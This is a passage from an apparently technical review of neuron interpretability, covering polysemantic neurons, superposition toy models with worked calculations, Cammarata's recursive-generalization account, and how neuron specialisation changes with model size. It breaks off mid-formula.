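Top-activating examples can also hide that a unit responds to several things. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, fed BERT sentences from four collections and read the ten that most activated each unit. On questions from the website Quora, unit 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. Its top sentences from novels described characters taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Anyone who used just one of these collections would have seen what looked like a single concept.

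Across the four collections, the units had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. But random directions looked just as meaningful:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| A single unit | 80% |
| A random direction | 82% |
| Random selection | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a theme. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction leads to a different group of neighbours in each. Annotators may also have seen some patterns that weren't there, since they varied widely in how many they found.

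Some units did show the same tendency in all four collections. The researchers divided each unit's activations into five bands and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. In the Wikipedia subset, this happened for 29.6% of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but four independent collections would almost never agree by chance.

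The units in this study were coordinates of BERT's final output for a special token at the start of each sentence, not MLP neurons. Like residual-stream coordinates, these are arbitrary in theory, so there was little reason to expect them to be cleaner than random directions. The study provides little evidence about how common polysemantic MLP neurons are, but its warning about relying on one dataset still applies to MLP neurons.

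A broad dataset reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token, using the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. The top texts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes a shared pattern more convincing. However, the study did not examine the neurons' weaker activations.

### Combinations of concepts

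A neuron that fits no single label may still fit a combination of labels. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection by joining its concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier and used Network Dissection's top-0.5% threshold. For each neuron, they began with the single concepts that had the highest IoU, added one concept at a time, and kept the ten best formulas at each step.

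Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 by adding tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, and excluding football fields. Across all neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons together with their formulas. They judged that 40 of them (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 fell into these groups:

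| Type | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related concepts | 50 | towers, or things found in bathrooms |
| A shared appearance without an obvious link in meaning | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

The images of the cradle, bus and fire escape share vertical rails, but the dataset had no label for them, so the combination looks like a typical polysemantic mixture. Someone who read only the formulas would have counted many of the 28 neurons in this group as polysemantic, which could have raised the polysemantic share from 31% to as much as 53%.

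The formulas still describe the neurons poorly. Two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.099 share only about 18% of their area. Part of the mismatch comes from the threshold. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the neuron counts as active on only 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even if every active pixel shows the concept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that the search can also miss the best formula, because it doesn't check every possibility, which would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations in this setting.

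The formulas also cover only the strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) therefore groups a neuron's activations into several ranges and searches for a formula for each range.

### Different concepts at different activation levels

If each of a neuron's meanings had its own range of activations, the size of an activation would show which meaning was present. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested this on texts with class labels, such as news stories about world affairs, sport, business or technology. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they studied coordinates of a layer's output rather than MLP neurons. Each coordinate's activations for a given class roughly followed a bell curve, and the average often differed between classes.

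They assigned each class the range

[mean − 2.5 × sd, mean + 2.5 × sd]

which covers almost 99% of a bell curve. Suppose a unit averages 2 on sports stories and 4 on business stories, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. The ranges are 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, so the activation nearly always identifies the class. If the business average were 2.5 instead, about 89% of business stories would fall within the sports range.

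To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make models unable to recognise one class. They either set many units to zero on every text, or set a unit to zero only when its activation fell within the range for that class. On the news stories, accuracy fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model and method | Target class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, units always zero | 87.1 | 15.5 |
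| GPT-2, zero only within the range | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, units always zero | 93.4 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, zero only within the range | 93.5 | 48.4 |

Using ranges reduced the damage to other classes, but in Llama those classes still lost almost half their accuracy. The overlap between ranges differed greatly from model to model. In BERT, on encyclopedia entries from 14 categories, the ranges overlapped by less than 25% in 86% of comparisons between two classes. In Llama, on texts labelled by emotion, they overlapped by less than 25% in only 4% of comparisons and by more than 75% in 42%. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges only partly separate the concepts.

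Separate ranges also don't necessarily mean separate concepts. A unit that tracked how technical a text is would have different averages for sport, business and technology while representing only one property. And it's unclear whether the model uses the ranges. A single ReLU neuron that takes one coordinate as input can only respond more, or only less, as that coordinate grows, so it can't pick out a middle range by itself.

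### What a count depends on

Published results range from a minority of mixed neurons to several meanings per neuron:

| Study | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas | 128 neurons of a scene classifier | 31% polysemantic |
| Goh and colleagues | 50 neurons of CLIP | 18% polysemantic |
| Geva and colleagues | 160 neurons of a 16-layer language model | 3.6 patterns per neuron |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Output coordinates of BERT | 2.5 patterns per unit |
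| Liu and colleagues | Frequently active neurons of Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron |

The networks differ, but so do the rules for counting. One choice is how far below the top activations to look. Imagine a neuron that fires on 100 French tokens with an activation of 9 and on 400 assorted tokens with an activation of 1:

| Activations considered | Share that is French |
|---|---|
| The 100 strongest | 100% |
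| All, weighted by size | 69% |
| All, counted equally | 20% |

Weighting activations by size makes sense if larger ones affect the output more, as they do in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Even a unit that responds almost entirely to one thing when strongly active can respond to a mix of things when weakly active. Bricken and colleagues found a direction in that model that detects Arabic script. When its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were.

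A count of polysemantic neurons also depends on what the researcher treats as one concept. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the concept is mammals and polysemantic if the concepts are species. Bricken and colleagues describe another neuron in their small model as responding to a mixture of non-English languages, which could count as several concepts or as the single concept "not English".

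Words with several senses can also make a neuron look polysemantic. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" will respond to it in text about both rivers and money, which an automatic score may treat as unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores to a dataset built around such words. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron, the two inputs shared a word form rather than representing truly different concepts. The share may well be lower in ordinary text, which isn't selected for ambiguous words.

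A neuron can also respond to several different triggers but have the same effect on the model's answer each time. Mu and Andreas examined a model that judges whether a second sentence follows from a first or contradicts it. One neuron fires when the second sentence contains "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping", and its output weights favour the answer "contradiction".

Finally, the number of units that count as polysemantic depends on whether positive and negative activations are treated separately. Haider and colleagues called a unit polysemantic if it ranked in the top 30% for more than one class. On film reviews, the top units for positive and negative reviews overlapped by more than 60%, while two random selections would overlap by about 30%. But they ranked units by the average size of their activations, ignoring the sign. A unit that was always 5 on positive reviews and −5 on negative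 ones would rank high for both and count as polysemantic, even though the sign of its activation would separate the two classes perfectly.

The two poles of a gated neuron often respond to different things, so counts of poles are not directly comparable with counts of whole neurons. A 2026 estimate is that about 90% of poles in a large language model have one main function. If the poles of each neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, but those with two different functions would still count as polysemantic when read as a whole.

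## Why do neurons come to carry several meanings?

Since 2022, the usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network with too few neurons gives some features overlapping directions and occasionally confuses them as a result. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that this was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples, and that a neuron mostly gains new meanings by extending the ones it has. Neurons with several meanings can also arise in a network that has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

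The reason a neuron carries several meanings affects how useful a label for one of them is. Knowing one meaning is a good starting point for finding another if one developed from the other, but it helps little if the two share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other.

### A network with too little room

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of n artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze these n values into m hidden units, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct them:

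h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that one feature gets in the hidden layer. Multiplying h by the transpose Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions, and b is a list of biases. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, meaning how much an error on it counts.

Representing an extra feature lowers the error on that feature. But if its direction isn't at right angles to the others, the features produce false readings on one another when active, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Without the ReLU, interference always adds more error than representing the extra feature removes, so the network represents only the m most important features. The ReLU reduces the error from interference by turning negative false readings into zero, and a negative bias can remove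 small positive ones.

In one experiment, a network had to represent 20 features of decreasing importance with five hidden units. When every feature was always active, the network represented only the five most important, as a linear network would. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones stayed free of overlap longest.

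### Two features on one hidden unit

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single hidden unit. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, independently of the other. Let the weights be +1 and −1, with no biases:

h = x₁ − x₂

x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

x′₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the network correctly reconstructs 0.8 and 0. If only the second is active, at 0.8, then h is −0.8 and the network correctly reconstructs 0 and 0.8. If both are active, at 0.8 and 0.3, then h is 0.5 and the network reconstructs 0.5 and 0. Both reconstructed values are too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two original values.

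For two random numbers between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6. Two such squared errors add up to 1/3 on average, and they occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². The expected squared error from sharing the unit is therefore p²/3.

The network could instead give the unit to one feature and always guess the average value of the other, p/2. The cost is then the variance of the neglected feature. Its square averages p/3 and the square of its average is p²/4, so the variance is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is cheaper when

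p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which means p < 4/7

| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of sharing | Cost of keeping one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.000033 | 0.0033 |

When features are rare, sharing a neuron causes less error by a factor of about 1/p, where p is the probability that a feature is present. Many features of text are very rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about some individual people, including several of the researchers themselves, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

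The threshold depends on the features' relative importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I ≤ 1, sharing is better than dropping the second feature when p < 4I / (2 + 5I). For I = 0.1, that means p < 0.16. Sharing also causes errors on the more important feature, so including a minor feature is worthwhile only when the two are rarely active together.

The same arithmetic shows which features should share a unit. If r is the probability that both features are active at once, the loss from sharing is r/3. Two features that never occur together can therefore share a unit without loss, however different they are.

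Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved this two-feature case exactly, leaving out biases, in a comment published with the paper. He found another solution for features that are common and important, in which both weights are about 0.71. The unit carries the sum of the features, and the network reconstructs each as half of that sum. The loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for keeping one feature and guessing the other's average. However, the two features cannot be distinguished from the unit's value.

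With more hidden units, the feature directions form regular shapes. Five equally important features in two units form a pentagon when each feature is active 5% of the time. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. The reading on each of the other two features is −0.81, which the ReLU removes. A negative bias can reduce the 0.31.

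High-dimensional spaces have room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, but a network can't use them all at once because the active features would interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues derive a limit on how many features fit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Up to a constant, the limit is m / (p × log(1/p)), where m is the number of hidden units and p is the probability that a feature is active. For a fixed p, the limit grows only in proportion to m. Making features ten times rarer, from 1% to 0.1%, raises it nearly sevenfold.

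### From shared directions to polysemantic neurons

The hidden layer of this model has no privileged basis. For any rotation O, (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so rotating all the directions together leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The model therefore shows that features can share dimensions, but not that they share neurons.

Polysemantic neurons appear in a variant that also applies a ReLU to the hidden layer:

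h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The weights +1 and −1 no longer let two features share one neuron, because ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is zero whenever only the second feature is active. The network has to use several neurons together. Elhage and colleagues gave it ten features and five neurons, trained 1,000 copies at each level of sparsity, and examined the copy with the lowest loss. As the features became rarer, neurons that represented one feature gave way to neurons that represented several, though both kinds could exist in the same network.

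A nonlinear hidden layer doesn't help a network that only has to copy its input. When the researchers added biases to that layer, the network learned only positive ones, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU is linear. So they switched to a task that requires the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of 100 inputs with 40 neurons. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each input needs two neurons for an exact answer, and 40 neurons can handle only 20 inputs this way.

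When inputs were often active, each neuron served only one, but when inputs were rare, the network handled more of them by sharing neurons. The neurons that served the most important inputs tended to stay monosemantic. Many others had one large weight and several small ones, so their strongest activations would come almost entirely from one input and their weaker activations from a mixture. Researchers often see the same pattern in language models, but the cause may be different.

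One arrangement in this network protects one feature at the expense of another. A neuron reads input a with weight 2 and input b with weight −½, and its output weights are ½ for a and 2 for b. If a is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to the estimate for a but wrongly adds 4 to the estimate for b. If b is −1, the activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to the estimate for b and wrongly adds only ¼ to the estimate for a. A second neuron lowers the estimate for b whenever a would wrongly raise it.

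Other apparent demonstrations need careful interpretation. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examined a toy network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, and traced the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training labels. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

These experiments show that superposition can happen when features are rare, known in advance and too numerous for the layer. They don't establish that a language model's MLP neurons meet those conditions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons include that noise would build up if every part of the network used superposition, and that the stream needs compression much more than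 the neurons do. Llama 3.1 8B has 112 MLP neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at Anthropic, still assume both kinds of overlap in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They treat neurons as polysemantic and add that even the features in a perfect list would have to pass information through the narrow stream. They look for a side effect they call interference weights. These are useless or harmful connections between interpretable components that exist only because the components' directions overlap.

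### Causes other than superposition

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons could be polysemantic in a network that represents no more features than it has neurons.

The first reason is that features lie along directions that don't match the neurons, as in the rotated example of French texts and recipes. This can happen when training stops at a good solution that isn't the best one. Keeping features on separate neurons helps mainly when they occur together. If two independent features are each active on 1% of inputs, they occur together on only one input in 10,000, so separating them helps little. The post considers such imperfect solutions one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. Features may also start out on the same neuron by chance and stay there.

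Training can also merge two features that usually occur together, because a single neuron for a weighted combination of them captures most of what matters about both. People may not notice the correlation, which could involve something like a trace left by a particular camera. According to the post, such correlations probably don't explain the clearest cases in language models, where the concepts seem unrelated.

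A computation may also need neurons that mix quantities people think of as separate. Suppose a small ReLU network has to multiply two numbers, x and y. It can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate each square with straight segments. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A neuron that helps with the first square becomes active when x + y is large. Someone who varied one number at a time would find that the neuron responds to large x and also to large y, and might call it polysemantic. But there are only two quantities and four neurons in the post's example, so the network is not short of room. One could equally say that the neuron has a single meaning, x + y.

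The second possibility is a nonlinear code, in which the meaning of an activation depends on its size as well as its direction. Elhage and colleagues give an extreme example that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down to a whole number. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.82, t is 0.382. The first digit gives x to the nearest tenth below, and the remaining digits give y. A neuron with activation t would look like a confused mixture of x and y, although the code keeps them apart. Networks can only approximate the sudden jumps in this formula, and Elhage and colleagues think that large models are unlikely to use such codes widely.

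There is some evidence that the magnitude of activations affects the output of real networks. Black and colleagues found that scaling the activations of one InceptionV1 layer up or down could change the network's classification from cougar to fire screen. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt optimised the vector for this purpose, so the experiment shows how the model can process a direction, but not that ordinary text produces activations coded in this way.

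The third possibility is that a network computes without separable features. It could memorise arbitrary labels by storing them as the digits of one number. For example, the digits 10110010 could hold yes-or-no labels for eight items, and a neuron that helped to look them up might be active for items 1, 3, 4 and 7, which have only their label in common. Theorists use such constructions to prove how much a network of a given size can store. According to the post, they are too contrived for training to find, at least in their exact form.

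Its author had no concrete demonstration of any of these three causes in a real model, and thought superposition probably accounted for a substantial share of polysemantic neurons. The author wanted to distinguish the observation that neurons are polysemantic from the explanation for it.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes the several meanings to a process during training that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops like a branch that sprouts smaller branches. The neuron first detects one pattern, then extends to a related one, then to one related to that. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" extended to "diy", and then to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last patterns would find no connection.

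The idea appeared briefly in the 2021 study of CLIP's neurons, which Cammarata co-wrote before he had watched neurons develop during training. He now reports seeing the process everywhere he has looked, including among the least readable neurons of retrained InceptionV1 networks.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a press report on Nick Cammarata's essay, gives an example from vision. A neuron might start by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers, then extend to other yellow things because of the colour, to balls because of the round shape, and to dogs in fields of flowers because they appear in the same pictures. Eventually it might also respond to green broccoli, which shares neither a colour nor a setting with the rapeseed flowers.

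This flexibility is also the main weakness of the explanation. If colour, shape, spelling, sound, setting and the next word all count as links, and a chain can have several steps, one could connect almost any two concepts after the fact. The "iy" example is more persuasive than plausible links alone because it relies on the order in which the neuron acquired its meanings, which a person can't invent afterwards. A useful control would be to take meanings from two randomly chosen neurons and test how often someone could build an equally convincing chain between them.

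*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado but also, rarely, to "Tornado". It is hard to tell why the neuron carries both meanings. It might be because the two words end almost alike, or because Colorado has tornadoes. But the meanings could also share the neuron because they seldom come up together. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

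### The car-and-dog circuit

Olah and colleagues introduced the term "superposition" to this literature when describing a circuit in InceptionV1. One neuron in the circuit detects cars by responding to windows at the top of a patch and wheels at the bottom. Its output went to several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, rather than to another car neuron as they had expected.

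Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing was in some sense deliberate. The network could already separate cars from dogs, since it had a clean car neuron, but it then mixed that neuron's signal with others. They suggested that this saved neurons for more important tasks, and that later layers could recover both features as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together.

An invented example shows how later neurons could recover the separate meanings. Suppose three neurons each detect a different kind of dog. A dog activates one of them at 1, and a car activates all three at 0.5. A later neuron that adds the three activations with a bias of −1 receives 0.5 for a car and 0 for a dog, so it detects cars. Another neuron could subtract half of the second and third activations from the first, which gives 1 for the first kind of dog and 0 for a car. The car is represented by a pattern across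 the three neurons, and no single neuron's activation is enough to identify it.

Cammarata, who found the original circuit with Chris Olah, now says that no later neuron reads such a combination. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, as the fronts of cars and the faces of dogs looking into the camera do. InceptionV1's training data contained far more pictures of dogs than of cars, so images optimised to activate these neurons came to resemble dogs, which made the neurons look like dog detectors. Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace the signal and cut connections, and found that the signal later splits between circuits for recognising cars and circuits for recognising dogs.

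On this reading, later layers still combine neurons, but each neuron contributes something true of the object. For example, "faces the camera" and "has wheels" together suggest the front of a car. This is ordinary composition, and researchers can understand each connection without first finding all the others.

According to the same report, Cammarata reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V-shaped outlines. Pointed fox faces, flames, the noses of cars and jets of water from fireboats activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. If that is right, a plain drawing of a V should activate the neuron and a round-faced cat should not. The explanation covers inputs that are neither cats nor cars, which supports it, but it is less clear how it accounts for the whiskers and furry cat legs that Olah and colleagues reported.

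Losing these examples weakens the historical case for superposition in InceptionV1 but doesn't rule it out elsewhere in the network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers, which split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and uncovered curve detectors that no single neuron had revealed. These curve detectors suggest that some features lack a neuron of their own. The split neurons are weaker evidence about the cause, because an autoencoder might equally separate the meanings of a neuron that had acquired them by generalization.

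### Which meanings should share a neuron?

The two explanations make different predictions:

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings that share a neuron | Those that rarely occur together, related or not | Those connected by a chain of resemblances or associations |
| Order during training | No particular order | A core meaning first, then its extensions |
| Inputs between two meanings | Need not activate the neuron | Often activate it |
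| How later layers use the neuron | With others that cancel the wrong meaning | As evidence of a property, alone or with others |
| Effect of adding neurons | Unrelated meanings separate | Broad concepts divide into narrower ones |

In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, correlations between features strongly affected which ones overlapped. Cammarata describes superposition as a theory on which we learn almost nothing from which features a neuron groups together, because many other groupings would have worked nearly as well, but this is too strong for the toy model. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, while those that did got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring ones if there was less. When room was very short, the network kept only their average. Fur, ears and eyes might then merge into something like "animal", which would look much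 like a coarser concept formed by generalization.

Evidence that neurons' groupings of meanings aren't random doesn't settle the dispute between recursive generalization and superposition. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic structure carries over between language models with different architectures and training, and that it reflects stable associations which people only partly understand. Recursive generalization would produce shared groupings if the models learned the same associations, but so would superposition if their training texts had similar patterns of co-occurrence.

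Superposition and generalization can both explain why many pairs of concepts share a neuron. "Monday" and "Tuesday", for example, are closely related and never occupy the same token. Pairs that are unrelated and rarely occur together are more informative. Superposition easily explains the neuron for citations, dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, while generalization would need a chain of related concepts connecting them. Other concepts, such as wheels and windscreens, are related and often occur together. Generalization allows these to share a neuron, but superposition should keep them apart unless the layer has far fewer neurons than concepts to represent.

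A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that carried two unrelated features in superposition would probably add some of both to the residual stream each time it fired. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct helps the model name both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it have little in common, but it promotes "John" in both cases. This counts against the simplest form of superposition, in which a neuron's output is as mixed as its input. The example doesn't show why these two uses came to share a neuron, since any neuron that promotes a common name will be useful in unrelated contexts.

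Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models should need less superposition. Superposition is useful in an ordinary model partly because a neuron dedicated to a rare feature would be inactive most of the time but would still use computation. A mixture-of-experts model skips most of its neurons on any given token, so it can have more specialised neurons for the same amount of computation. Cammarata's audits found roughly the same proportion of readable neurons in both kinds of model. This is some evidence against the view that superposition causes most mixed neurons, but the audits were preliminary, and a proper test would compare models that match in size and training data.

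A more direct experiment would retrain the network on data in which two unrelated concepts that share a neuron often occur together, while each still occurs alone. In the toy model, sharing adds r/3 to the loss, where r is the rate at which the concepts occur together. Raising r from 0.0001 to 0.005 would make this penalty 50 times as large and push the features apart. If the neuron had instead come to respond to the second concept by generalizing from the first, training on them together more often would create no such pressure to separate them.

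## Does the method need a network that is large for its task?

The evidence only partly supports the idea that reading single neurons works well in networks that are large for their task and badly in small ones. Larger networks do contain more specialised neurons, as expected if neurons carry several meanings because a layer has too few of them. But some small networks are readable too, and some neurons carry several meanings even when the network has more neurons than its task needs.

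### The capacity argument

If a layer has at least one neuron for each feature the task requires, every feature can have its own neuron. If it has fewer, the network can leave some features out, merge related features into a coarser one, or give features overlapping directions.

Neurons can be readable even when a layer has too few of them for its task. For example, a layer too small to represent poodles and beagles separately can leave out beagles and have a clean neuron for poodles, or merge the two and have a clean neuron for dogs. Neurons end up with unrelated meanings only when the layer represents features as overlapping directions. This can happen even in a layer with enough neurons, because training may not find the arrangement with one feature per neuron.

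*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats a layer's dimensions as a limited budget that the network divides among its features. If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its share of the budget is

capacity of feature i = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The capacity is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and it falls as the overlap grows. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, for example, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about 0.4, so together they use the whole budget of 2.

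Neurons can be unreadable even when every feature has a capacity of 1. In the earlier example of French texts and recipes, the two directions were at right angles, but neither matched a neuron.

### Why text prediction may always need more features

An image classifier with 1,000 classes may need only a limited number of features. A model that predicts text can use many more, because almost any name, fact or phrase helps to predict the next word in some text.

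The phrases a language model represents could alone outnumber its neurons. Many words consist of several tokens, and a pair of words such as "social security" means something different from its parts. Gurnee and colleagues argue in their sparse probing study that early layers combine tokens into a far larger "pseudo-vocabulary" of words and phrases. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs. Most of these never occur, but the largest model in the study has only about 524,000 neurons to represent phrases and everything else.

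Phrases can also share neurons with little interference, since only one pair of tokens can end at any given position. The "social security" neurons mentioned earlier also fire on unrelated phrases, but when Gurnee and colleagues summed the activations of three of them in the same layer, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. This shows that the three neurons together identify the phrase, but not that any later neuron computes the sum.

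This kind of sharing may be concentrated in the early layers. A neuron that detects phrases in superposition should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so that weak partial matches don't activate it. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers. In the middle layers, they found apparently monosemantic neurons for broad contexts. For example, one responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. A context like this affects predictions throughout a document and can occur alongside many other features, so interference would be harmful.

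Adding neurons may not remove the shortage, because larger models also learn more features. Under one hypothesis about scaling, models learn features roughly in order of how much each reduces the loss, so larger models learn a larger number of rare features. If so, the number of features m grows along with the number of neurons n.

A model doesn't need a separate feature for everything it can distinguish. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model could represent a living female footballer by combining these two with a neuron for football.

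Nobody has independently counted the features that text prediction requires, so researchers can't check directly whether n exceeds m. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, researchers who want to show that a layer represents more features than its width have to recover that many features with a stated decoding method.

### Features can share a neuron by chance

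Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, trace some polysemantic neurons to the random weights at the start of training. By chance, these weights leave every neuron slightly correlated with many features, and training strengthens some of these correlations. If training also favours having few active neurons, for instance through a penalty on activations, the neuron with the strongest initial correlation with a feature tends to become the only one that represents it. If the same neuron happens to start with the strongest correlation with both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

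Suppose each of m features picks one of n neurons at random. Any two features pick the same neuron with probability 1/n, and there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of features, so

expected number of colliding pairs = m(m − 1) / 2n

For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this gives 9,900 / 2,000, or about 5. The chance of no collisions is about 0.6%. The table shows how collisions among 100 features become rarer as the layer grows.

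| Neurons | Expected colliding pairs | Features that share a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1% |

Extra room therefore helps, but even with ten times as many neurons as features, about one feature in eleven still shares.

Not all of these collisions remain after training. Lecomte et al. trained toy networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. About half of the expected collisions remained, leaving roughly 64 polysemantic neurons in the smallest network and 4 in the largest. When two features pushed a neuron in the same direction, they interfered with each other, and the neuron kept only the stronger one. When they pushed it in opposite directions, both could remain. The remaining polysemantic neurons therefore had one feature for positive activations and another for negative ones, so reading the two signs separately would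 have isolated each feature.

Each input to the toy networks also contained only one feature, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If features had sometimes occurred together, sharing would have caused errors that training could reduce by separating them. But unrelated features rarely occur together in real data, so this pressure may be weak. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that Lecomte et al. also observed this sharing in trained models.

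### Language models of different sizes

If more features have their own neuron in larger models, one-neuron probes should work better there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on seven Pythia models with between about 12,000 and 524,000 neurons. On average, larger models did represent a feature with fewer neurons, but the trend differed greatly between features. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a few neurons as models grew, while results for parts of speech and compound words barely changed. Some of the simplest properties of text were easiest to detect from a single neuron in the smallest models.

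The researchers suggest that larger models gain dedicated neurons for features that smaller models represent poorly or not at all, but may also split a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then work less well in the larger model, even if each neuron there had a clearer meaning.

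Ablating one of the French-text neurons mentioned earlier did 40 times less damage in the largest model than in the smallest. The largest model has about 44 times as many neurons, so this is what one would expect if more neurons shared the same work, though the comparison covers only one neuron from each model. The label "French" could be equally accurate in both models and still explain much less of how the larger one handles French.

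*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* extends the comparison to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. The researchers ran pairs of independently trained models on the same inputs and looked for neurons that were each other's closest match by correlation. They call these Rosetta neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons R grew with the total number of neurons N as

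R = c × N^α

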